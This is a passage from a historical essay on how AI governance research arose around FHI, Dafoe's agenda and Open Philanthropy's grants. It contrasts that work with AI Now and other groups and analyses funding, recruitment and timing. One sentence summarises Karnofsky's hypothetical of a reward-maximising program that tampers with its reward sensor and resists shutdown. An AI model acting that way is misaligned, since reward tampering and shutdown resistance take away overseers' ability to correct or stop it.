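| Tegmark | Organising support for AI safety and against autonomous weapons | The same, with principles on races and shared benefit | Added a little |
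| Yudkowsky | Alignment | Alignment | Neither |

None of the five announced that he had changed his politics, which counts against the view that politics determines what people study. Politics could still have some influence, since Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both put misalignment first throughout these years and their politics may have been part of the reason.

### Dividing the change between old and new people

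Five careers can't tell us how much of the whole field's change came from people like Bostrom. The simple formula for separating updating from turnover assumes that nobody leaves, so it needs another term. Call the insiders who remain throughout "stayers". As before, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are their average share of work on power before and after the change, *e* is the entrants' average, and *s* is the entrants' fraction of the new field. Let *b* be the leavers' average and *t* their fraction of the old field. Then:

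new average = *a*₁ + *s*(*e* − *a*₁)

old average = *a*₀ + *t*(*b* − *a*₀)

and subtracting one from the other gives

change = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + *s*(*e* − *a*₁) − *t*(*b* − *a*₀)

The total change equals the shift among people who stayed, plus the effect of entrants who differ from the stayers at the end of the period, minus the effect of leavers who differed from the stayers at the start. The first term measures changed minds, and the other two measure turnover.

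Here is an invented example. Ten insiders go from spending 10% of their work on power to spending 20%. Nobody leaves, and fifteen entrants arrive who each spend 70%. The field now has 25 people, of whom 60% are new, and its average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50%. So the average has risen by 40 points:

- changed minds: 20 − 10 = 10 points
- entry: 0.6 × (70 − 20) = 30 points

If the old field had also contained two people who devoted 4% of their work to power and then left, its average would have been 9%. Their departure would account for one more point of the rise, although nobody would have become more interested in power.

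The split depends partly on the choice of method. The calculation above attributes to changed minds the whole rise that would have happened if no one had joined. The simple formula instead compares the entrants with the insiders' original 10%, and counts the insiders' shift only for the 40% of the new field that they make up. Changed minds would then account for 0.4 × 10 = 4 points and entry for 0.6 × (70 − 10) = 36. Both methods give the same total and neither is wrong, but a critic who wants newcomers to matter more will prefer the second.

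Entry will look large in any small group that hires quickly. In the photograph of the Oxford programme's launch, Bostrom is the only one of the nine people who was an established writer on AI risk. With eight newcomers and one insider, the formula would attribute most of the change to entry even if Bostrom had doubled the time he spent on governance and had picked all eight newcomers for that work.

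### Who chose the newcomers

The method's serious flaw is that insiders may have recruited the entrants to work on power, in which case the 30 points in the example partly reflect the insiders' own priorities. Similarly, a university that opens a Chinese department will employ many more Chinese speakers, but the reasons for opening the department explain the increase better than the teachers' love of the language does.

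In principle we could divide the entry term again. Let *e*\* be the share of their work that the entrants would have given to power if they had been free to study any aspect of AI. Then:

*s*(*e* − *a*₁) = *s*(*e*\* − *a*₁) + *s*(*e* − *e*\*)

The *e*\* − *a*₁ part reflects the entrants' own interests, and the *e* − *e*\* part reflects the jobs they took. If the fifteen entrants in the example would have chosen 30% on their own, their interests account for 0.6 × (30 − 20) = 6 of the 30 points and their jobs for the other 24. Their politics could explain at most those 6 points. Nobody can observe *e*\*, so the best substitutes are what people worked on before they arrived and what their recruiters asked for.

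Judging by Dafoe's earlier work, *e*\* should be high, because he had studied war for years and had a theory of military competition before he wrote to Bostrom. But the insiders were also interested in policy before Dafoe contacted them in 2016, so neither side can take all the credit. The summary of the grant Bostrom won in 2015, which Kumar reproduces, describes a planned centre for AI policy that would study the "strategic implications" of AI.

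Carrick Flynn did much of the later recruiting. By September 2017 he had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. In advice to effective altruists that month, which he has since marked as no longer his view, he wrote that the field was held back because it lacked people who could untangle enormous, poorly defined questions. Bostrom was his example of someone who could. He also wanted specialists in Chinese politics, international relations, law, forecasting and quantitative social science to work on topics including arms races, cooperation between states and preventing great-power war.

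This reads like a description of Ding, Zwetsloot and Zhang. If an insider had written it in 2015, selection would explain most of the change. But Flynn was a newcomer himself and wrote it after Dafoe had drafted his agenda, so Flynn may have been passing on Dafoe's priorities rather than Bostrom's. Flynn doesn't seem to have been selected for governance work either, since he came to the subject on his own after he joined. He had flown over from the United States at four days' notice for a three-week contract as an office manager, hoping to learn the field. Sandberg quotes Bostrom's recollection that Flynn came with a Yale law degree to help with "the lowest-level office tasks".

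Flynn was choosing people for their outlook as well as their skills. He told them to go to effective altruist meetings, read the movement's forums and stay in touch, and he hoped that AI strategy would become a sub-community within it. One reader asked why he planned to train effective altruists in these subjects when professors who already had the expertise held office hours. A field that recruits this way will tend to get people who rank dangers as its insiders do, whatever party they vote for.

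Other recruiters described the subject similarly. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, introduced AI policy by asking who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, how to stop organisations from deploying one too early to beat a competitor, and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an arms race. A listener would have learned from these questions that politics could make AI unsafe, but the questions would not have led them to think about what a government might do to its own citizens with a system that worked.

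Dafoe's agenda also contains evidence of insiders' influence. In the first footnote, Dafoe thanks 39 people for comments, conversations and related work. Seven of them are prominent insiders. Bostrom, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Shulman are among those he thanks "especially". The other three are Yudkowsky, Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI. Several of the same people commented on the paper he wrote with Bostrom and Flynn.

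Being thanked in a paper doesn't prove that someone controlled the work, since authors also thank people who disagreed with them, people who might fund the next project, and people whose suggestions they ignored. Dafoe also thanks established scholars of international relations such as Duncan Snidal, and nobody would infer that Snidal set the agenda. But the long list does show that the leading insiders knew what Dafoe was doing and that at least some of them helped. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers forced new subjects on reluctant established researchers.

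In a note at the end of his list of four sources of catastrophe, Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey "for suggesting this clear statement of the risks". The note is attached to the last item, value erosion from competition, so Dewey may have suggested only that item or the whole list. Either way, an insider whom FHI had hired to work on technical safety helped word at least one threat model in which every machine does what its owner tells it to.

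The entrants also influenced the insiders. In his paper on openness, Bostrom thanks Dafoe and says he is "especially grateful" to Flynn and Shulman for help with parts of the manuscript. Dafoe had only recently written to him, and Flynn had been at FHI for perhaps a year. So the 10 points that the formula would credit to changed minds may partly reflect the entrants' influence on the insiders, just as the 30 points partly reflect the insiders' choice of entrants. Better data on how everyone spent their time wouldn't separate these effects, because the two groups were reading and rewriting each other's drafts.

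It is easier to see what the newcomers learned from the insiders than who deserves the credit. In 2017, Flynn thought researchers could safely recommend only three or four things to governments. He was sure of three: funding safety research, adopting the common good principle and avoiding arms races. Insiders had been urging all three for years. He also reported that thoughtful people had tentatively suggested to him that antitrust law and competition might be bad for the world, and that invasive surveillance and more concentrated companies might be good for it. He found these arguments very counter-intuitive, and he could not have picked them up from libertarians. They make sense to someone who has learned to think that more teams usually means less care, and who worries more about accidents than about monopolies.

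## Funding and outside events as rival causes

Insiders could recruit newcomers only if someone paid their salaries, and for a long time few funders did. According to Sandberg's figures, FHI's main donors gave it a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016. About 60% came from the Oxford Martin School and about a fifth from the insurance company Amlin, which funded research on whether insurers that use the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg recalls that in the early years researchers sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

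Funding might explain the rise of governance research better than anyone's politics. Donors might have asked for the research, or they might have paid for work the Future of Humanity Institute already wanted to do. Events such as AlphaGo's victory might also explain the rise, since they could have alarmed people of every political view.

### The grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and leading researchers from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, their agreement persuaded Musk to give $10 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million.

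Most of the projects whose summaries the Future of Life Institute published were technical, but some weren't. Peter Asaro proposed to study who is liable when a machine breaks the law, and Heather Roff proposed to study how people could keep control of AI-driven weapons. Bostrom's policy centre received about a fifth of the money.

The institute had asked for this kind of work. Its call for proposals, as described by Open Philanthropy, mentioned new centres focusing on policy as well as research projects. Tegmark and Tallinn were among the institute's founders, so the request came from insiders. Bostrom's application also went beyond technical safety. According to Kumar, the research subjects it identified included race dynamics and whether a single power or several would dominate the world.

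In December, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects, gave the new Cambridge centre more money than the whole 2015 round had provided. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the centre would bring together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to study the near and distant future. But insiders had written the proposal, and the organisers said in a Future of Life Institute news release that they were building on the agenda from the institute's Puerto Rico conference.

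From 2016, Open Philanthropy was the main donor to AI governance. The table lists the grants that founded or enlarged the groups, and a few that brought governance research to other institutions.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | Bostrom's policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge | $1,500,000 | Policies to reduce the long-term risks of AI |
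| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Cambridge, with three partner universities | £10,000,000 | Opportunities and challenges of AI |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Preliminary work on AI policy questions |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | $1,995,425 | Financial reserves and new staff |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Two fellows, research and meetings on AI governance |
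| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yale | $299,320 | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI |
| Undated, after the Yale grant | Open Philanthropy | Oxford | £323,646 | The same research, with Dafoe now at Oxford |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | Up to £13,428,434 | Risks from AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
| Undated | Future of Life Institute | Dafoe | $276,000 | Institutions for governing advanced AI |
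| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown University | $55,000,000 | A think tank on security and new technology |

Funding often arrived after the work had started. Dafoe and Flynn were setting up the Yale group in 2016, but the grant described in Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* came the following July. It expanded Dafoe's existing project by paying for two research assistants, travel and his move to Oxford.

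FHI's 2017 grant is even better evidence that researchers led and donors followed. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) explains that £1 million would go into reserves, so that FHI could hire people without waiting for the next academic grant. Open Philanthropy earmarked nothing for governance and listed FHI's limited experience of policy analysis as a reservation. FHI itself named AI strategy, including geopolitics and governance, as one of four themes that the money would support. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* noted that the earlier grant had helped to pay for Dafoe's programme.

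Money alone was also not enough. Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 award was never spent, because the Faculty of Philosophy couldn't process the hiring and later froze it.

### How Open Philanthropy ranked the dangers

Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's leader, explained his priorities in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, posted in May 2016, before the foundation made most of these grants. He was concerned with "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He divided its dangers into misuse, accidents and other risks. He used "accidents" mostly for what others call misalignment.

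He first described misuse, in which AI might speed up the invention of some enormously powerful technology that could then serve "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". He thought the damage could be nearly limitless and might be permanent. He had the rough impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes made it important anyway. He warned against letting misuse dominate people's thinking about AI, but he still put both dangers in the highest class.

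He gave lower priority to job losses and inequality because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. Under this scheme, a company that used AI to seize political power would presumably count as misuse, while one that only became very rich would belong with the lower-priority risks.

Karnofsky distinguished misuse from accidents more sharply when he considered what to fund. He could list technical problems related to accidents that researchers could start on at once. For example, a program trained to earn as much reward as possible might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then resist being switched off. For misuse, he wanted people with policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond to various scenarios, perhaps starting with surveillance and drones.

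But he worried that such work could backfire. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do harm by slowing down useful systems or driving research underground or abroad. If he paid people to study misuse, they would have a reason to draw as much attention to it as they could, which might bring regulation too early.

This is some of the best evidence for the weak form of the critics' claim. A belief about government gave Karnofsky, an influential insider, a reason to hesitate over research on the abuse of power. A libertarian would probably share that belief, though people with other politics could hold it too. But his reasons were mostly about the AI of the time, which he thought posed few risks and did a lot of good. He was also willing to fund independent analysis of when regulation would be wise.

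His hesitation didn't last long. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) announced a grant for policy questions and cited Peter Eckersley's experience in technology policy and campaigning as a reason for choosing him. The law school grant followed five months later.

Even so, technical research got most of the early money. The Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total for AI risk at about $7.5 million that October. Of that, $5.5 million went to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley for AI compatible with human values. The four grants for policy and politics, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, UCLA, Yale and Oxford, total about $2.5 million.

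The Georgetown grant was 22 times as large as those four together. It paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), led by Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the American intelligence services. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains Open Philanthropy's reasoning. Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that security officials often cared too much about having better technology than their rivals. Better technology doesn't prevent accidents or what Danzig called "emergent effects", which appear in a system as a whole but can't be found in any one part. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy's examples for AI were arms races and a country striking first because it fears losing its weapons.

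The largest governance grant of the period, Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET, was chiefly a response to concerns about accidents, AI races and war. Open Philanthropy's staff mentioned deliberate misuse as a general risk, but their case for the grant didn't discuss dictatorship or the power of AI companies. They also repeated a worry Karnofsky had raised nearly three years earlier, that drawing attention to AI might bring premature regulation.

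### Whether money spread the founders' influence or weakened it

Open Philanthropy gave a few people a lot of discretion. Karnofsky wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that the foundation had designed its process to put major weight on the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers. Several of them, including Dewey and Muehlhauser, came from the old circle. Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant, and Nick Beckstead, who had co-written an FHI report with Bostrom in 2014, investigated the FHI grants.

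Beckstead supported FHI partly because he admired its founder, Bostrom. He praised Bostrom's originality, called *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also liked the researchers' "values aligned with effective altruism". Open Philanthropy's staff looked for something similar in Matheny, who they believed shared their interest in doing as much good as possible at a low cost. Karnofsky admitted that his advisers and the effective altruist community might be an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views. None of these people mentioned party politics as a criterion, and the outlook they selected for is compatible with many political views.

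The recipients were a more varied group than the people who chose them. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* names two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, as the project's leaders. CSET's announced team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former chief judge of a military appeals court and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control. Of the seven team members besides Matheny whom Open Philanthropy described, only Helen Toner had worked for the foundation. She had investigated the UCLA grant, then lived in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's centre.

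Open Philanthropy's money therefore gave the old circle less influence over who did the research, but more over which questions they worked on. A specialist in Chinese technology could join CSET without having read Bostrom, although a former head of MIRI had investigated the grant that paid for the job. Dafoe's centre remained more dependent on the circle. An EA Forum page on its funding up to July 2022 lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

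### Which events came early enough

China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 came too late to be the reason the groups were founded. When the Chinese government published it in July 2017, Bostrom's centre had already had its grant for two years, the Yale group was at work, and the workshop behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had met five months before. Dafoe wrote the first draft of his agenda that month. Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world came later still, in September.

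Both could have influenced what the groups did next. FHI published Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in March 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) describes the undated grant to Dafoe and lists four lines of work, starting with Chinese research and policy. The others are relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements, and the features of AI that matter to states. The Chinese plan probably gave insiders a particular country to study rather than a new fear, because they had been writing about races between states since at least 2009.

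The two events may also have helped create demand for CSET. The US Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Matheny as a member, so American politicians wanted advice by then. But Open Philanthropy didn't mention the Chinese plan or Putin in its case for the grant, and its worry about AI races was older than both.

AlphaGo is a more serious candidate. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, before the Yale group existed, and it prompted Dafoe to contact Bostrom. But it can't explain why Bostrom's team had included race dynamics in its application the year before, or why the Leverhulme Trust had paid for a second centre. Bostrom's paper on openness was out by April 2016. The same month Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had a draft on the making of the atomic bomb, which compared the secrecy and international rivalry around the bomb with those around AI. Ord could conceivably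 have written the draft in the month after the match, but FHI already had money for this research and didn't need AlphaGo to suggest it.

AlphaGo therefore probably changed who did the work and how soon, but not whether anyone did it. If Dafoe had waited until he had tenure, as he had planned, FHI would still have had a policy centre and a reason to staff it. It might have hired philosophers, and its agenda would probably have included less about war.

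The commercial growth of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, did come early enough to be a cause. Companies started investing heavily after the method's successes in image recognition in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe used the Atari game Frostbite to show how suddenly results could improve. Programs could barely play it from 2013 to mid-2015, and anyone who extended the trend might have expected them to match people between 2050 and 2100, but they did so by the end of 2015. Dafoe also thought AlphaGo had surprised people less because of a technical breakthrough than because a company had quietly put a lot of talent and money into the problem.

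This growth can explain why donors and researchers took AI more seriously in 2015 than in 2010. It doesn't explain well which dangers they chose, because everyone could see the same progress, yet some worried about runaway machines and others about dictators.

### Dafoe's two-year lag

Dafoe thought that interest in governance had the same causes as interest in AI safety, and that it probably came two years later because social scientists were further from the technology than AI researchers.

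He took the interval from two conferences. At the time of the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, he said, AI safety was almost taboo among AI researchers. According to one story, a doctoral student and supervisor met there, and neither had known the other was interested. By the Asilomar conference in January 2017, safety research was flourishing, with published agendas and leading laboratories taking part. Several people at Asilomar said AI strategy was where safety had been two years before.

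If Dafoe is right, the founders' politics aren't needed to explain the timing. The first researchers would have studied misalignment because they understood machines, and work on politics would have begun when people with that expertise joined the field.

But the two causes that he and Wiblin discussed, AlphaGo and *Superintelligence*, came at very different times. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 14 months after the Puerto Rico conference, so it could have increased interest in safety but not started it. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before either kind of research took off. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) presented FHI's growth as following the book's success and mentioned Musk's endorsement of it. So one of the best candidates for a common cause is a founder's book, and the founders remain part of the explanation under the lag account,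 even if it makes their party politics irrelevant.

The length of the lag depends on what we measure. The Future of Life Institute funded technical research and Bostrom's policy centre in the same round, so by that measure there was no lag. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of technical research questions, appeared in June 2016, and Dafoe published his agenda 26 months later. Open Philanthropy made its large grant to Russell's centre in 2016 and its much larger one to CSET in January 2019. Money for policy was available early, but ideas and people took longer to arrive, as we'd expect if social scientists were slow to notice AI.

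Karnofsky's reasoning could have produced the same delay. He thought that if technical research showed that accidents were easy to prevent, people could focus on misuse. A donor who believes this has a reason to fund technical work first, however quickly social scientists notice the problem.

Dafoe's explanation also doesn't fit the field's founders well. Bostrom is a philosopher, and he wrote about both misalignment and singletons long before most AI researchers would discuss either. Frey, an economist, joined an Oxford programme on future technology that began in 2011. Neither needed AI researchers to take up the subject first. Dafoe's claim is more plausible for the two professions as a whole than for the small group that started the field.

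Dafoe's account is also ambiguous. He described governance research both as having the same causes as safety research and as following directly from concern about transformative AI. If the first explanation is right, a political scientist who had never met anyone from FHI could have watched AlphaGo win and started work on AI and war. If the second is right, she would have needed contact with people who already worried about advanced AI, and their views would probably have influenced which questions she asked. Sandberg recalled that FHI took up governance because technical safety might not be enough, which supports the second explanation.

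Records of when and why individual social scientists took up the subject would help settle this. Dafoe's account would gain support if many of them started around 2017, whatever their politics, and gave progress in AI as their reason. A later burst of progress would be another test. Social scientists who already follow AI should respond sooner, so the lag should shrink. If it stayed at two years, distance from the technology would be a poor explanation for it.

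The account would be doubtful if many social scientists had started to study AI and power before 2015, or if scholars on the left had responded to the same news much sooner than colleagues with the same training but different politics. The most useful evidence would come from researchers who had no contact with FHI or its donors, since neither Bostrom nor Open Philanthropy could have chosen their research topics.

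## Groups founded outside the AI risk network

Other groups founded in 2016 and 2017 also studied AI and society, but neither Bostrom nor Open Philanthropy chose their subjects. Their founders had seen the same progress in AI as the researchers at Oxford, but unlike those researchers, the groups mostly didn't study dictatorship, oligopoly or war. This suggests that progress in AI alone did not cause the rise of governance research.

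### AI Now, the Harvard–MIT fund and the Partnership on AI

AI Now began as a one-day event at New York University (NYU) on 7 July 2016, with the Obama White House as a partner. Its chairs were Kate Crawford, who had attacked the alarm about superintelligence in the New York Times the month before, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare during the day, and the evening was open to the public. NYU Law said the event focused on the next five to ten years.

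Crawford and Whittaker turned AI Now into a research institute in November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reported that they worked with the American Civil Liberties Union and that their advisory board included a former Obama official and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which fights racial discrimination in court. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, supported AI Now's 2018 report and, according to the institute, the previous one. The institute's allies and subjects place it on the left in American terms, though it didn't declare support for a party. Its 2018 symposium, described in its *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability*, had one panel on inequality and "austerity politics" and another on labour organising.

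The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative started at Harvard and MIT in January 2017 with a $27 million fund. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network each gave $10 million, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. Omidyar Network describes its own purpose as harnessing "the power of markets". Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, was one of the five men Altman suggested in 2015 should decide how to use the first general AI.

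The donors said they wanted AI to serve the public interest, which people of any party could support. They asked, among other things, how engineers and entrepreneurs could keep innovating and making a profit while the public stayed informed. The fund began with a round of grants, which the MIT Media Lab announced later that year in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million for work on the quality of news, criminal justice and self-driving cars.

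Technology companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that the Partnership had over 90 companies and non-profits as members and was exploring recommendations for best practice. Recommendations suit companies well because they aren't binding.

### What each group meant by power

AI Now's researchers noted in their 2016 report that only "a handful of large actors" had the means to build AI (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). Dafoe made much the same observation two years later. He then asked how wealth would be shared among countries and workers, while AI Now's researchers asked what happens to people who have to deal with AI systems at work or in court.

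In *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) described employers buying software that tracks staff and ranks job applicants. Workers often don't know what the software measures or why it led to somebody's dismissal, so they have nothing specific to argue against. Campolo and colleagues feared that this kind of management would replace bargaining between workers and employers and increase "owner power under the guise of technical neutrality".

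Their first recommendation was that public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Suppose a court buys software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, the defendant can't challenge the score, the judge can't explain it, and neither the court nor the vendor has to answer for the power they share over the defendant.

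A year later, in *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) asked companies to waive trade secrecy when they sell such systems to governments. They also reported that the American immigration service had changed its risk-assessment algorithm so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody. Like the obedient machines in the Oxford group's stories, the software did exactly what its owner wanted, but this owner was an ordinary government agency.

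Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worried instead about AI moving judgement away from people in many areas at once. He thought this was sometimes good but could also separate big decisions from human understanding and accountability. On this view, the public can lose control without anyone trying to take it.

| | Who holds power | Over whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe's agenda | A dictator, a state with a military lead, or a few very large firms | Whole populations and rival states | Once AI is far more capable than in 2018 |
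| AI Now | Employers, police, public agencies and their software suppliers | Workers, defendants, immigrants and people on welfare | Already, and over the next five to ten years |
| Harvard–MIT fund | Whoever builds or uses systems that make hidden decisions | Newsreaders, borrowers and defendants | Already |

AI Now would treat software that rejects most black applicants for a job as a central case. Dafoe's agenda leaves such software out because the agenda covers only extreme risks. One of its central topics is a surprise attack on a rival's nuclear missiles, which does not appear in AI Now's recommendations.

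### Whether the founders explain the difference

This comparison supports the critics' general claim. Everyone could see the same progress in AI, but people with different values and allies chose different problems. Crawford had given a reason in the essay that Boing Boing excerpted, writing that people who already face bias don't need to wait for a superintelligence, because AI threatens them now. AI Now also focused on companies much more than the Oxford group did, as one would expect from people on the left.

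The evidence supports the libertarian version of the claim less well. A libertarian could support a ban on secret algorithms in courts and welfare offices. Campolo and colleagues also introduced their section on rights with the recent rise of political authoritarianism, so they too were wary of governments. Whittaker and colleagues listed "a highly concentrated AI sector" among the causes of poor accountability, but none of their ten recommendations in 2018 was to break up the big companies. AI Now and the Oxford group both feared the state, and they differed more over which victims they had in mind.

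Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace this contrast to moral values. They suggest that AI safety researchers mainly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers prioritize the worst off. They add that differences in background and privilege may partly explain these values, which is close to what Crawford argued. If founders' values explain the contrast, longtermism is a more likely explanation than libertarianism.

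The two communities also have different beliefs about the technology, and Bristow and colleagues think the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root disagreements. Someone who considers such AI practically impossible has no reason to study it, whatever their politics, and would have little reason to study what a state could do with AI far more advanced than today's.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* offers a rough check on this, because Brundage, Avin and their co-authors looked only about five years ahead. Over that shorter period, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge wrote about police surveillance of protesters and about platforms that manipulate the news, as AI Now might have done. But most of the people causing harm in their examples were still attackers, such as criminals and assassins, while AI Now wrote about employers and judges doing their normal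 jobs. So beliefs about how far AI will advance seem to explain part of the difference but leave a good deal of it unexplained.

Differences in training could explain some of the rest. The report on malicious use had several authors from security organisations. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of critical theory, science and technology studies, and research on biased algorithms. But Dafoe had left science and technology studies over a disagreement, so in his case, at least, the difference in outlook came before the difference in training.

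Donors may also have influenced what the groups studied. The Harvard–MIT fund paid both AI Now and the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, whose founding proposal was written by people in the AI risk network. With this money, the Cambridge centre studied how to make AI decisions interpretable before a European data protection law took effect, and AI Now studied bias, data collection and healthcare. Both projects were about existing systems, so a donor interested in current AI could apparently get even a centre with roots in that network to study it. The AI Now Institute says it doesn't let funders or affiliated institutions dictate its research. Its founders, Crawford and Whittaker, called for limits on technology companies while working for Microsoft and Google respectively, which is some evidence for this.

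The groups were also not fully independent of each other. Crawford complained in the New York Times that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and inspired many conferences, so she knew what the older network studied. She and Whittaker may have chosen some subjects because that network neglected them, in which case the two agendas would differ more than their founders' interests did.

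This research also didn't all start with the same events. Belfield dates the first of the new groups, which studied fairness and accountability in machine learning, to December 2014, more than a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. His list has only eight groups founded by November 2017, plus the Partnership on AI. They differ in founders, training, donors and beliefs all at once, so we can't tell from these nine cases how much each factor mattered.

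### Project Maven and the power of AI workers

AI Now's recommendations on labour changed between 2017 and 2018, although its founders stayed the same. In 2017 they were about people whose employers use AI to manage them. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues added recommendations about the people who build AI. They wanted companies to protect staff who refuse to work on a project for reasons of conscience, and to give ordinary employees seats on the board. They attributed the change to a wave of protests by technology workers that year.

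In March 2018, news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a drone surveillance programme of the US Department of Defense. In April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the work. Google announced in June that it wouldn't renew the contract, and published a set of principles for AI. In October it dropped out of bidding for a large cloud-computing contract with the same department.

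Other protests had less clear results. Employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce asked their companies to stop working with the immigration authorities, and Belfield still listed the dispute as unresolved two years later. Google staff also objected to Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote anonymously that fighting one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to settle such claims in private arbitration.

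Belfield, one of the entrants at Cambridge, tried to explain when such protests succeed. He used a standard definition of bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or bear one's own. By this measure, Google's engineers were strong:

- Google's services need constant maintenance, so the company couldn't stockpile its product and wait for the protest to end.
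- It depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, unlike a firm such as Palantir, which has a few large clients.
- Replacements were hard to find. Newcomers with little or no experience in industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares.

AI workers' weaknesses were that few belonged to a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield also warned that the shortage of skilled people might not last. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so the severity of the shortage was unclear. He cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

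He described the dispute over military AI as a game in which employees, managers and the government each have a veto. He thought managers and the government had perhaps believed they were the only two players. Engineers at a private company could therefore refuse to cooperate, much like the officers in Dafoe's agenda, and the Pentagon had already lost a contractor because engineers refused.

The study is only suggestive, because Belfield chose prominent examples to illustrate his argument and didn't compare them with a full set of protests. Google may also have had other reasons to give up the contract. But the study shows that someone at an institute Tallinn co-founded was taking corporate conduct seriously by 2020. Belfield referred his readers to AI Now for a fuller account of the protests, so he was also reading the other side's work.

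### How separate safety and ethics research remain

Belfield treated all these people as a single "AI community" with a shared culture, and counted the Asilomar principles and the founding of AI Now among its achievements. Co-authorship records suggest there are two communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) covers 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics between 2020 and 2025.

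They started with 102,329 papers and two lists of keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to remove those whose main subject was something else. This left 6,442 papers. They gave each one a score:

score = safety keywords matched ÷ all keywords matched

A paper that scores 1 is purely about safety, and one that scores 0 is purely about ethics. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 in between, or 9.5% of the total.

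Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The share would have been about half if authors had chosen partners regardless of side, because the two sides are nearly equal in size.

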